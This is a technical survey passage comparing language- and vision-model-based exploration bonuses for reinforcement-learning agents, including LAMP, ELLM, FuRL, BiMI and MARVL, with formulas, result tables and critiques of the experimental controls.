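The limits on the bonus weight no longer apply once pretraining is over, because hovering then earns nothing and success still pays.

Pretraining reduces the weight on an exploration bonus to zero in a single step. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more gradual approach, in which the weight can shrink during training.

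The agent still begins the task with whatever it learned from the bonus. Suppose a Q-learning agent received a similarity of 0.25 per step for hovering in pretraining. With γ = 0.99, it has learned to value hovering at 0.25/0.01 = 25, while the task reward is only 1. Hovering now earns no reward, so each update multiplies its estimated value by 1 − α(1 − γ), which is 0.999 for a learning rate α of 0.1. The estimate takes about 3,200 updates to fall below 1, and until then the agent prefers hovering even if it already knows the value of finishing.

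Pretraining also changes which actions the agent tries. If a task requires five particular moves in a row and an untrained policy chooses each with probability 1/4, the agent succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If pretraining raises each probability to 1/2, the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts. If it lowers each to 1/20, the agent succeeds once in 3.2 million. In a sparse task, pretraining that makes the required moves less likely can therefore delay the first success past the end of the training run, even though the optimal policy has not changed.

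Ending the bonus early would not have prevented the NetHack agent's trick either, because the agent could have learned the survival skills it needed during pretraining.

### LAMP and its many instructions

LAMP, the method in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, pretrains the agent on many instructions rather than one task description. At the start of each episode, the program places random objects on a table and draws an instruction about one of them, such as "Pick up the mug". The policy receives the instruction as a vector, along with the camera image. After the episode, R3M scores each frame for how well the instruction explains the change since the first frame. ChatGPT supplied the sentence patterns and synonyms for the objects. Some instructions are commands and others describe a finished action, and they may refer to a robot gripper or a human hand.

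Adeniji and colleagues add a novelty bonus from Plan2Explore. In this method, several networks predict the next state in the agent's own compressed representation, and the bonus is the amount by which they disagree. They disagree most where the agent has little experience. The pretraining reward is

r = 0.9 · r_novelty + 0.1 · r_R3M

These weights do not mean that novelty supplied nine tenths of the reward, because the two signals can have different scales.

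To make the agent cope with varied scenes, the program covered the table, walls and floor with 96 combinations of textures cut from first-person videos. One time in five, it used RLBench's standard appearance instead. The agent then trained on individual RLBench tasks in the standard scenes, with a fixed instruction for each task that roughly matched the goal.

Over three seeds, LAMP matched or beat pretraining with Plan2Explore alone, and it consistently learned faster than training from scratch. Plan2Explore alone also beat training from scratch on most tasks, so novelty may account for much of LAMP's gain. Random Network Distillation did worse than Plan2Explore at picking up a cup and pushing a button, but better at taking the lid off a saucepan, where LAMP still beat both.

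In this second phase, the agent received a shaped reward computed from the simulator's exact state, which guides even an untrained agent from its first episode. LAMP's faster learning could therefore come from better visual features or a better model of how objects move, rather than from finding success sooner. The experiment does not show how much pretraining would help in a sparse task. The benefit might be larger, since an agent that already reaches for objects is more likely to lift one by accident, but it might also vanish if the pretrained agent never happens to complete the whole task.

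Pretraining also has to save more time than it takes. Pretraining for 100,000 steps took 20 to 24 hours, while training on a task for the same number of steps took 16 to 19 hours. For a single task, pretraining therefore takes longer than the training it is meant to shorten, unless that training runs well beyond 100,000 steps. It becomes more attractive if one pretrained agent is used for many tasks.

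The choice of instruction for the second phase also matters. For the task of placing a phone on its base, Adeniji and colleagues tried the original instruction and nine rewordings, then kept the one that gave the pretrained policy the highest return, which improved later learning. The best wording was different for each of the three seeds, although all the sentences described nearly the same action.

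### Relevant instructions and lines from Shakespeare

If the R3M score helps because it reflects what the words mean, agents pretrained on irrelevant text should do much worse. Adeniji and colleagues tested this by replacing the instructions with lines from *Hamlet*. Agents pretrained on Shakespeare later learned about as well as agents pretrained on relevant instructions without the novelty bonus, but much worse with it.

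No movement of a robot arm fulfils a line from *Hamlet*, so the relevance of the text cannot explain the result without novelty. The variety of the lines may explain it. Each line produces a somewhat different reward, and an agent that practises for many different rewards may learn features and movements that suit a new task. Another possibility is that R3M rewards any visible change since the first frame, regardless of the text, because it learned to give scores that rise over the course of a video. The arm could then earn reward just by moving things. Pretraining on one irrelevant sentence throughout would help separate these explanations, since it removes the variety but keeps any general preference for change.

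To explain the result with novelty, Adeniji and colleagues suggest that Plan2Explore already makes the agent visit many states, so the language score is useful only if it directs the agent towards the relevant ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why adding the novelty bonus made Shakespeare pretraining worse than Shakespeare alone, even though novelty helps by itself. The main experiments had only three seeds, so one or two poor runs could produce a large gap.

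A milder test compared relevant and irrelevant verbs and nouns on the task of picking up a cup. Varied wordings with relevant verbs and nouns did best, and the plain "Pick up the [object]" also worked well. But the "irrelevant" verbs include "seized", "gripped" and even "lift up", so the comparison is weak evidence about whether relevance matters. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that the style of instruction makes no extreme difference.

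They also varied the weights on the two rewards. Novelty alone and the R3M score alone performed about equally well, and a mixture did best. Larger weights on novelty generally worked better. This suggests that the language score adds something to novelty, but the Shakespeare result leaves unclear how much of this comes from the meaning of the instructions.

Another test replaced R3M with a score based on CLIP:

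r = (v_t − v_0) · (u − u_0)

Here v_t and v_0 are the vectors of the current and first images, u is the vector of the instruction, and u_0 is the vector of its opposite, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Unlike plain similarity, the CLIP score is zero at the start of every episode, so a scene that already resembles the instruction gives no reward until it changes. Pretraining with this score also worked reasonably well for picking up a cup, though R3M was more consistent.

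### Goals proposed by a language model

LAMP draws its instructions at random, while ELLM asks a language model what would be sensible to do next. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023), a program describes the agent's surroundings in words and sends the description to the model, together with a list of available verbs and the question "What do you do?" The model might suggest chopping a tree or attacking a zombie. After the agent acts, a captioning program describes what happened, and a text encoder compares this caption with each suggested goal. If Δ is the highest cosine similarity among the goals, the reward is

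r = Δ if Δ > T, and 0 otherwise

where T is a threshold. The program removes goals that the agent has already achieved in the episode, so the agent cannot collect the same reward repeatedly.

ELLM's reward compares text with text, and in the main experiments the captions came from the simulator's internal state. These experiments therefore test whether sensible goals help an agent explore when success is easy to recognise. An image-text bonus also depends on recognising success from pixels.

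In a modified version of Crafter, ELLM agents unlocked about six of the 22 achievements per episode during pretraining. Agents with an exact reward for every sensible goal unlocked nine, and novelty-seeking agents fewer than three. One novelty baseline received exact rewards for performing any action the game could express, including nonsense such as drinking a tree, but only once per goal in each episode. Since this baseline shared ELLM's limit on repetition and had more accurate rewards, its low score is good evidence that the language model's choice of goals mattered.

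The language model's suggestions were far from perfect, as the table shows.

| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Does not fit the current situation | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | 5.0% | 0% |

Bad suggestions do no harm if the agent cannot carry them out, and nearly all the impossible and ill-timed ones were harmless for this reason. Nearly a third of the rewards still went to senseless actions. The agent had done what the language model suggested, so these rewards were not false positives in the usual sense. The agents could apparently waste some effort on these actions without much harm, since each was rewarded only once per episode.

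Du and colleagues also replaced the perfect captions with those of a trained image-captioning model, which rarely missed an achievement but often reported achievements that had not happened. Performance fell but remained relatively good over three seeds. However, the program used the captioner only after actions that the game had recorded as successful, so failed attempts could not earn a reward. This weakens the evidence that false positives do limited damage in pretraining.

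Missing suggestions caused a more lasting problem. The language model never proposed making a wood pickaxe, which the game requires for mining stone, so an agent with no other source of reward has no reason to learn this step. The argument that false negatives are relatively harmless is weaker here, because there is no task reward to make up for them.

In the second environment, Housekeep, an agent had to put five misplaced household objects where people would expect them. The language model set goals by answering yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. In two of the four tasks, it identified 86% and 88% of the correct pairings, and ELLM succeeded much more often than the baselines during pretraining. In the other two, it identified 50% and 67%, and ELLM's advantage was smaller or absent.

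### The objection to the simplified game

Huang and colleagues object that ELLM's success in Crafter depended on a simplified environment, with a reduced observation and action space, internal game information and hand-made combinations of actions. They write that in the original game, the ELLM agent did no better than agents with only a novelty bonus.

This objection is partly right. The captions did come from internal game information, and Du and colleagues also made enemies easier to defeat and halved the wood needed for a crafting table. But they enlarged the set of actions. The original game has a single "do" command, which attacks a zombie or eats a plant depending on what the agent faces. They replaced it with separate combinations of verbs and nouns, many of them useless. A language model helps more when there are more useless actions to rule out, so this change probably favoured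 ELLM without making the game simpler.

Huang and colleagues' results for the original game come from ELLM-, which follows preset expert instructions, so these results do not test goals chosen by a language model in a separate pretraining phase.

### Using a pretrained policy on a new task

The simplest way to use pretraining is to continue training the same network on the new task. In Crafter, this worked badly for every pretraining method Du and colleagues tried. They suggest that the features and return estimates an agent needs change too much between pretraining and the new task, especially when rewards become rarer or more frequent. A simple case is the earlier example of an estimate of 25 in a task that gives a reward of 1. Adeniji and colleagues partly avoided the problem by retraining only a linear layer of the network that estimates returns, while adapting the rest of the agent in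 full.

Du and colleagues had more success when they started a new agent and used the pretrained one only to suggest actions. Their learning algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimated return and occasionally takes a random one. They replaced half of these random actions with actions from the pretrained policy. The new agent's estimates retain nothing from the bonus, and the remaining random choices ensure that it still tries every action. At worst, a useless pretrained policy halves the rate at which the agent tries any given action at random.

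On seven Crafter tasks, with five seeds each, only ELLM had some success on every task. Results varied widely between tasks and seeds. Agents reliably learned to place crafting tables and attack cows, because most had already done so in pretraining. Few had learned to make wood swords during pretraining, and how soon they learned afterwards depended largely on chance. The version that did best on average also received the list of subgoals for each task, which a task reward alone does not provide.

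In Housekeep, ordinary continued training worked better, and ELLM matched or beat the baselines. The novelty-based baselines came closer to ELLM when the pretrained policy only suggested actions. This fits the idea that suggestions are a safer way to use pretraining that matches the task poorly.

### Interesting images instead of instructions

A more recent method needs neither instructions nor captions. *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an environment, asked which was more interesting, and trained a reward model on the answers, much as the NetHack study did with Llama 2's preferences between game messages. In recordings of a simulated robot desk and a dungeon game, the reward peaked at moments such as opening a drawer or picking up a key.

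An agent that maximises only this reward could open the drawer and stay there. Sancaktar and colleagues expected it to get stuck in such local optima, so they added Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus with a variable weight:

r = r_interest + β · r_disagreement

The weight β is small while the agent is in a dull state and larger once r_interest passes a threshold. This threshold adjusts to the rewards the agent has recently predicted. The agent first heads for something interesting, such as a key, and then has more reason to try unfamiliar actions there, such as picking it up. LAMP, by contrast, uses the same weights in every state.

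Sancaktar and colleagues report that the agent interacted with objects more during exploration and learned later tasks faster. The method first needs images of a range of events for GPT-4 to rank, which Plan2Explore collected in 500,000 steps for the dungeon game and a million for the robot desk. If an event never occurs in this first stage, it is missing from the images GPT-4 ranks, and the reward model has to score it by its resemblance to other images.

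### Novelty measured with language-trained encoders

In pretraining, the agent receives the bonus first and the task reward later. Tam and colleagues instead used both rewards throughout training. They computed their novelty bonus with encoders trained on captions and tested it on sparse-reward tasks in simulated rooms. The agent had to lift an object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a toy in a house with several rooms. Success ended the episode with a reward of 1.

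With the Never Give Up bonus, replacing the usual visual features with those from an encoder trained on captioned images reduced the training needed by 50–70% for lifting and putting, and by 18–38% for finding, depending on the encoder. With a bonus based on prediction error, similar to Random Network Distillation, the agent learned the toy-finding task 41% faster.

These gains could have come from any good image encoder, so Tam and colleagues repeated the experiment with one trained to classify single objects in ImageNet photographs. This encoder helped somewhat with lifting and putting but hurt exploration in the finding task, where the scenes contain many objects. To test whether fixing the features in advance was enough to produce the gains, they froze the visual features that an ordinary Never Give Up agent had learned and gave them to a new agent. The new agent learned no faster than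 one that learned its features during training.

Tam and colleagues ran a control that is more informative about the role of meaning than LAMP's Shakespeare test. One version of their agent received a bonus for images whose correct captions a network could not yet predict. For another version, they grouped the images by an arbitrary visual feature and gave each group a caption, so that each caption was about as common as before but no longer described the picture. The agent with these scrambled captions learned to lift objects faster than one with an ordinary visual novelty bonus, but it failed at the harder putting and finding tasks. The agent with correct captions did better. Sorting many images into fewer groups seems to help with an easy task, while harder tasks need groups that correspond to real objects and events.

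In a simulated city with no task reward, the experimenters counted how many of 1,024 map squares the agent visited per episode. Some of the squares were unreachable.

| Source of the novelty bonus | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 60 |
| Visual features learned during training | 83 |
| ImageNet encoder | 111 |
| CLIP image encoder | 153 |
| CLIP text encoder, with exact captions | 225 |
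| Agent's true map square | 539 |

Over five runs, CLIP's image encoder led the agent to cover nearly twice as much of the map as the learned features did. Exact captions did better still, so the image encoder missed some of the useful information in a caption. The bonus based on true location did best by far, as expected when the aim is to cover a map.

The baseline in the room tasks may have been weak. Tam and colleagues tuned the bonus weight separately for each agent. For lifting and putting, the best weight was 0.029 with CLIP's image encoder but 0.00000031 with the ordinary visual features, about 90,000 times smaller. They normalised the CLIP bonus but may not have normalised the other, so the two weights are not directly comparable. Still, the ordinary bonus may have been so unhelpful that the best weight almost switched it off. The reported savings would then be relative to an agent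 with almost no bonus.

### The same idea in grid worlds

Despite MiniGrid's abstract pictures, Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP there with some success. Their bonus is

r_bonus = ‖v_{t+1} − v_t‖ / √N

where v_t and v_{t+1} are the CLIP vectors of successive images and N is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. An agent that stands still earns nothing. Without the division by √N, it could swing between two different-looking states for ever. With the division, 100 visits to each state earn about 37 times the difference between their vectors instead of 200 times. The total still grows without limit in a long enough episode, whereas dividing by the cube of the count, as in the NetHack study, keeps it bounded.

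Gupta and colleagues compared this bonus with RIDE, which has the same formula but learns its vectors during training. The final return, averaged over nine tasks, was 86% higher with CLIP than with RIDE. Almost all the difference came from three tasks on which RIDE scored zero. In two of these, an obstructed maze and a corridor with a hidden key, the CLIP agent scored 0.96 and 0.90.

Part of this advantage came from the form of the input. Both methods received pictures, whereas RIDE originally received a compact numerical code for each square. In *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*, Andres and Del Ser (2024) restored the numerical code for RIDE, kept pictures for CLIP, and used a different learning algorithm. The table gives the millions of steps each agent needed to reach the optimal policy. A dash means the agent did not learn.

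| Task | RIDE, partial view | CLIP, partial view | RIDE, full view | CLIP, full view | CLIP, full view, no visit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 rooms, size 4 | 1.53 | 4.03 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 14.92 |
| 7 rooms, size 8 | – | – | – | 2.8 | 11.89 |
| 12 rooms, size 10 | – | – | – | 4.06 | 25.32 |
| Key corridor, smaller | 6.82 | 5.29 | 2.07 | 5.13 | 7.12 |
| Key corridor, larger | – | 17.06 | 7.92 | 8.15 | – |
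| Obstructed maze | 39.03 | 19.92 | 29.02 | 16.53 | 15.54 |

With the numerical code, RIDE solved both the obstructed maze and the smaller key corridor. CLIP still learned the maze faster and was the only method to learn the two harder room tasks, but RIDE was faster in several other comparisons. RIDE's original scores of zero therefore mainly show that it struggled to learn from pictures.

The visit count was as important as the encoder. Removing the count made the CLIP agent about 26 times slower in the easiest room task and kept it from learning in the larger key corridor, but made little difference in the maze. The count came from the game's numerical code. A robot with a camera does not have this code, so its designer would need a way to decide when two camera images show the same state.

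In the full-view columns, the bonus was computed from the whole map, while the agent still saw only the squares near it. Gupta and colleagues tried this after their agents failed in the largest room tasks. When the bonus used the partial view, those agents spent most of the episode moving from square to square to change the picture in front of them. When it used the full map, they reached average returns of 0.63 and 0.64. A simulator can easily provide a full view, and a fixed camera above a table might provide one for a robot.

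Novelty in CLIP's vector space can still distract an agent from its task. In some tasks, agents with a larger bonus weight pursued variety instead of the goal and failed to learn. Agents could solve most tasks with a weight of 0.02 or 0.005. Gupta and colleagues also tested a grid-world version of the television showing static, a ball that changed colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The CLIP agent reached nearly the same return as without the ball, but needed 19 million frames instead of 7 million. A person would mention the ball's colour, but would describe static in the same words every time, which was the argument for using language-trained vectors. CLIP also distinguishes colours well. In a test on one MiniGrid picture, it gave 79% to a description with the right colours and 20% to one that called the blue squares green.

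### Novelty tied to objects and predictions

Later work has looked for signals more selective than the distance between two image vectors. In *CDE* (2025), a vision-language model marks the pixels that belong to the relevant object, and the agent learns to reproduce this mask. The agent's error, limited to between 0 and 1, becomes a bonus added to the task reward in five simulated manipulation tasks. The error should be low in familiar states, so the agent earns more by finding new views or positions of the object, and it should earn less for new views of the rest of the room. Unlike a similarity score, the bonus also shrinks as the agent learns.

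The agent in *What You Think is What You See* (2026) is a vision-language model that, before each action, writes a prediction of what will happen next. The bonus is the scaled error between the model's internal vector at the end of this prediction and a vector computed from the image that follows, and it is added to the task reward. Training also adjusts the visual part of the model to reduce this error, while the language part stays fixed during this step to preserve its reasoning. The bonus is largest where the model's written predictions are wrong, so the agent gains little bonus from repeating an action once it can predict the result. Television static could still earn a large bonus because training can't make the next frame predictable, unless the vectors for all frames of static are similar.

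## Experiments with corrected bonuses

Researchers have also tried to correct the similarity score so that it can stay in the reward throughout training. Fu and colleagues' method, FuRL, averaged 76.0% success on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 37.0% for the task reward alone and 28.0% for the task reward plus LIV similarity. More than half of the improvement over LIV came when they added a second agent that never receives the similarity score, so the correction explains only part of it. Other corrections have also outperformed raw similarity, but they have not always outperformed the task reward alone or a novelty bonus.

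### How FuRL works

FuRL leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adds a small two-layer network after each of the model's encoders. The bonus is the cosine similarity between the outputs of these two networks. Training adjusts only the small networks, which takes much less computation than fine-tuning the whole model.

The program trains them to rank frames. Whenever frame a should score higher than frame b, the loss is

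loss = max(0, r(b) − r(a) + δ)

with a margin δ of 0.1. If a scores 0.32 and b scores 0.30, the order is right, but the loss is still 0.08 because the gap is smaller than the margin. The loss reaches zero when a leads by 0.1.

After the first success, the program applies this loss to two kinds of pairs:

- A frame from a successful episode should score higher than a frame from a failed one.
- Within a successful episode, a frame should score higher than the frame ten steps earlier.

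The comparison between episodes is crude. Successful and failed episodes begin with nearly the same scene, and no score can separate identical frames. A failed episode may also contain useful steps, such as reaching the handle, and the loss lowers the scores of those steps too. The comparison within an episode teaches the networks to raise the score as the task progresses.

Before the first success, the program has no successful episodes to learn from, so Fu and colleagues give it a picture of the completed task. The program takes two frames from failed episodes and measures how far each one's image vector lies from the vector of the goal image. If the distances differ by more than 0.2, it trains the networks to score the closer frame higher. In this phase, the program does not use the instruction to decide which frame is better.

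The second agent is meant to find the first success. Both agents use SAC, but the first learns from the task reward plus the bonus and the second from the task reward alone. At the start of each episode, the program picks a turn length of 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and the agents alternate control of the arm in turns of that length. Each agent learns from both agents' experience, using its own reward. If the bonus agent has left the arm in a corner, the second agent can move it out, and any success it has by accident starts the ranking. The agents stop alternating once they have collected 2,500 frames from successful episodes. The final test uses only the bonus agent.

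### Where FuRL's gains came from

The table gives the percentage of successful runs after Fu and colleagues added each part to the agent with raw LIV similarity. Each column also includes the parts to its left.

| Task | Second agent | Ranking | Goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a door | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Open a window | 80 | 100 | 100 |
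| Close a window | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Press a button from above | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open a drawer | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Push a puck to a goal | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a puck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insert a peg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 54.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |

Out of 50 runs, the second agent led to 13 more successes, the ranking to eight more, and the goal image to three more. The ranking helped on six tasks and hurt on none, so its benefit is probably real. Three more successes are too few to be confident that the goal image helped.

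The experiment has no control in which two agents train without the bonus. The agents in the "Second agent" column still used raw LIV similarity, so the jump from 28.0% to 54.0% has two possible explanations. The bonus agent may carry the arm to roughly the right place, where the other agent finds the handle by chance, in which case even a poor similarity score is useful. Alternatively, two agents taking turns may explore more widely than one, whatever their rewards. Training both agents on the task reward alone would distinguish between these explanations. If they also reached about 54%, raw similarity would have contributed nothing.

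With the second agent removed and the other parts kept, the method failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door. An ordinary agent with only the task reward had opened the door in about half of its runs. The bonus was therefore still harmful on the door task despite the goal image, and the ranking on successful episodes never started.

In another test, Fu and colleagues trained FuRL without the pretrained embeddings. This version's learning curves were worse than the full method's but better than those of the task reward alone, so part of the gain does not depend on what a vision-language model has learned from images and text. That part may come from the second agent, or from a score that the small networks learn from the agents' own successes. The full method's advantage over this version is therefore better evidence that pretraining helps than its advantage over the task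 reward alone.

The evidence on the instruction's wording is harder to interpret. On two tasks, a detailed instruction such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" led to faster learning than "Open a drawer", while the text "None" usually did poorly. But each task has only one instruction, so the text encoder always produces the same vector, which the network after it can learn to turn into almost any other. The wording should therefore matter less as training goes on. Fu and colleagues suggest that a good instruction helps the agent find its first success sooner. This is possible, but if the small networks start with random weights, the wording would have little effect even on the early scores.

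FuRL's advantage was smaller when the goal moved between episodes. Average success was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with raw similarity and a second agent, and 64.6% with the full method. The spread between seeds was 5 to 8 points, so the total gain is fairly reliable, but the contribution of each part is less certain. Success at pushing the puck dropped the most, from 80% with a fixed goal to 6%. Fu and colleagues note that the arm sometimes hid the puck or the goal from the camera. They also used the same goal image throughout, which usually showed the goal in the wrong place. Even the successful agent only shoved the puck, which is less reliable than the expert's grip when the goal is far away.

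FuRL does not depend on LIV. With CLIP as the underlying model, it reached 70%, compared with 38% for raw CLIP similarity. FuRL also worked when the agent received camera images instead of numerical readings, but that test covered only one task, opening a window.

No version succeeded at placing the puck or inserting the peg, both of which require the arm to grasp an object and then carry it. FuRL can make a rare success more useful, but neither agent ever succeeded, so the ranking on successful episodes could not begin. A picture of a peg in its hole also gives little guidance on grasping, because a gripper that has just closed on a peg still looks quite unlike the finished scene.

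### BiMI and a single payment for each instruction

Huang and colleagues' method, BiMI (binary mutual information), does not require the agent to succeed first. It keeps the fine-tuned CLIP models but changes when the agent receives a bonus. In the uncorrected version, the agent could get through the list of instructions just by accumulating low scores. With BiMI, it receives no bonus until the score passes a threshold. It then receives a single bonus, and the program moves to the next instruction.

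To set the threshold, the program scores a calibration set of recordings paired with the right instructions. The stated aim is for at least 90% of correct pairs to pass, so with 100 pairs the threshold would be near the tenth-lowest score. This limits false negatives but not false positives, because the calibration set contains no examples of wrong behaviour.

The published pseudocode doesn't match this aim, because it sets the threshold at roughly the 90th percentile of the correct pairs' scores, which would reject about nine correct pairs in ten. The reported recall of 95–98% suggests that the experiments used a much lower threshold, or that the code ranks the scores in the opposite direction.

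BiMI also reduces the payment for instructions that seem fulfilled too often:

r = max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0)

The term in square brackets is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q, and 0 otherwise. The deduction p is the share of steps in the previous training round at which the instruction seemed fulfilled.

Suppose the previous round had 1,000 steps. The score for "climb up the left ladder" passed the threshold at 600 steps, and the score for "jump to grab the key" passed it at 10. The deductions are 0.6 and 0.01, so the agent receives a bonus of 0.4 for the ladder and 0.99 for the key. If a score is below the threshold, the bonus is 0, because the formula has a minimum of 0.

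The idea comes from information theory. If an instruction seems fulfilled whatever the agent does, a high score reveals little about its behaviour. But the formula does not distinguish a model that scores too high from an agent that often does the right thing, so an agent that spends more time correctly climbing ladders lowers its own reward for doing so.

### Results with BiMI

Huang and colleagues tested the one-time bonus on both Pixl2R and ELLM-, with and without the deduction. They also combined the full method with the novelty bonus DEIR.

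| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Pixl2R, single payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| ELLM-, single payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.42 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM-, BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

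MiniGrid is the only one of the three environments where BiMI clearly beat the task reward without a novelty bonus. Most of the gain came from giving the bonus only once, which raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2. DEIR alone did much better than BiMI alone. Adding BiMI to DEIR raised the score by only 2.2 with Pixl2R and 0.7 with ELLM-, while the spreads of the combined scores were 2.15 and 6.19.

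In *Montezuma's Revenge*, BiMI alone was little better than plain PPO. BiMI combined with DEIR scored 0.267 ± 0.016 using Pixl2R, 53% more than DEIR alone, and 0.279 ± 0.078 using ELLM-. Raw similarity had added almost nothing to DEIR in this game. Huang and colleagues explain that BiMI's occasional rewards mark the important places, while the novelty bonus helps the agent explore between them. The map of rewards supports this, because the agent now received very little reward for falling off cliffs. It also picked up the key in the first room more often. This is the study's best result for similarity, although the agents were still far from mastering the game.

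All the versions did worse than plain PPO in Crafter. The deduction lowered Pixl2R's score from 10.7 to 7.95 and ELLM-'s from 11.1 to 9.42. An agent in Crafter has to drink water repeatedly to survive, and BiMI reduces the reward for such repetition. The single reward without the deduction did slightly better than raw similarity, so removing the deduction would help, but the fixed list of instructions would still suit the game poorly.

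Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved on raw similarity by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-. Raw similarity had scored below PPO in all three environments. In Crafter, BiMI and DEIR together improved on raw similarity by 17% and 22%, but the agents remained 35% and 22% below PPO.

### Stages and goal images in MARVL

BiMI gives up the gradual guidance of a similarity score to avoid rewarding wrong behaviour. Zhou and colleagues designed MARVL to keep that guidance by making the score follow progress more closely. MARVL adds the corrected score to a sparse task reward with a weight of 0.05, as in FuRL.

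MARVL first fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on 500 images of Meta-World scenes from several viewpoints. This encoder produces a scene vector, a second encoder produces a viewpoint vector, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the image from the two. During training, MARVL combines the scene vector of one image with the viewpoint vector of another. The decoder must produce an image of the first scene from the second viewpoint, which it can do well only if the scene vector contains little information about the camera. Another loss keeps the scene vectors matched with their instructions. After training, MARVL discards the viewpoint encoder.

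The task is then divided into stages, each with a short description and a goal image. For each stage, the program draws a line in CLIP's vector space from the image at the start to the goal image. It keeps movement along this line and shrinks movement in other directions:

P(x) = α · (part of x along the line) + (1 − α) · x

Here x is the change in the image vector since the stage began, and α is 0.8. If the vector has moved 0.1 along the line and 0.3 at right angles to it, the program keeps the 0.1 and reduces the 0.3 to 0.06. It adjusts the text similarly, using the difference between the stage description and the plain phrase "robot arm". The score is the cosine between the adjusted image and text vectors.

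Zhou and colleagues prove that this reduces noise at right angles to the line. To show that the score rises with progress, they must also assume that progress moves the image along the line on average, and that the line points in a suitable direction relative to the text. Neither assumption rules out misleading postures, as when the arm went to its final position without touching the door handle. An earlier stage that requires the gripper to reach the handle would make this mistake less likely. The program moves to the next stage only when the current image's similarity to the stage's goal image exceeds 0.997.

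The last correction filters out low scores. The program sets a threshold θ at the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the agent acts at random. It then converts each score s into

r_VLM = 1 / (1 + e^(−100(s − θ)))

A score equal to the threshold gives a reward of 0.5. A score 0.02 higher gives 0.88, and a score 0.05 lower gives less than 0.01. Unlike the threshold in BiMI, this one can be set without labelled recordings. However, the filter removes many small mistaken rewards but makes the remaining ones larger. MARVL gives the reward at every step, so if a wrong posture scores well above the threshold, the agent can receive almost 1 per step before weighting, compared with 0.25 for a raw similarity of 0.25.

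### How MARVL compares with FuRL

Zhou and colleagues trained agents on eight Meta-World tasks, including pushing, pressing a button, and opening doors and drawers. Each result is an average over five seeds. They report learning curves but no table of final success rates, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

On all eight tasks, MARVL succeeded more often and learned faster than FuRL, raw LIV similarity and the simpler method with a second agent. It matched an agent trained on Meta-World's detailed hand-written reward at pressing the button and closing the window, and outperformed that agent at opening the door and at pushing. MARVL used a single agent, so the comparison showing its advantage over the task reward is not missing a control, as FuRL's is.

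The comparison with FuRL is less certain. Zhou and colleagues write that they kept the baselines' original settings, but they list both ranking margins as 0.25, while the FuRL paper gives 0.1 for the scores and 0.2 for the distances to the goal image. They also used a learning rate three times as high and had every agent repeat each action ten times. These changes could have helped or hurt FuRL, and the curves do not show how it would have performed with its published settings.

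Removing parts of MARVL had different effects:

- Without the fine-tuning for viewpoint, performance was consistently worse.
- Without either the stages or the projection onto the line, agents learned more slowly but reached similar success in the end.
- Without the threshold, learning was slower at opening the door, and performance collapsed at pressing the button.

The benefit of viewpoint training is a little surprising, because the camera is fixed in an ordinary Meta-World run. In Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and appearance, MARVL kept a high success rate without further fine-tuning, while a version with the original CLIP did much worse. The 500 training images therefore seem to have taught CLIP something about robot scenes in general, not just about Meta-World.

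The goal images may also explain much of the improvement. In the main experiments, people collected them from successful simulator runs. The images show exactly where the button is and how the arm should approach it, while the instruction "Press a button from the top" contains neither detail. This makes it hard to accept Zhou and colleagues' argument that the stages add structure without adding meaning beyond the original instruction. The earlier kitchen test, in which CLIP ranked frames far better from a goal image than from a sentence, also suggests that goal images are valuable. Testing a version of MARVL with goal images and no text would show how much the language contributes.

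Zhou and colleagues' automated version supports the argument better. A language model divides the instruction into stages, and an image-editing model draws a goal image for each. Agents trained with these images learned even faster than agents trained with real simulator frames, though their results varied more during training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generated images match the text more closely because the model draws them from it. They also warn that a physically impossible image could mislead the agent.

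### Other recent corrections

*MVR* (2026) uses videos from several viewpoints instead of single images, and adds the resulting reward to the task reward. On Meta-World it roughly matched or beat FuRL, although the FuRL figures came from the original paper rather than a new run under the same conditions. FuRL did notably worse on HumanoidBench, a collection of tasks for a simulated humanoid, probably because the agent rarely found the successful episodes FuRL needs for its ranking. To save computation, the experimenters had also reduced how often FuRL used the vision-language model, which may have contributed.

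*From Demonstrations to Rewards* corrects the instruction and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before the agent starts training, the method searches for a wording that reduces false positives on three to ten demonstrations while still recognising the successes. The resulting reward beat other VLM-based rewards in several simulated robot tasks and also worked on a real robot. However, the method is meant for tasks without a hand-written reward, so these results do not establish how much the new wording would help in a bonus added to a sparse task reward.

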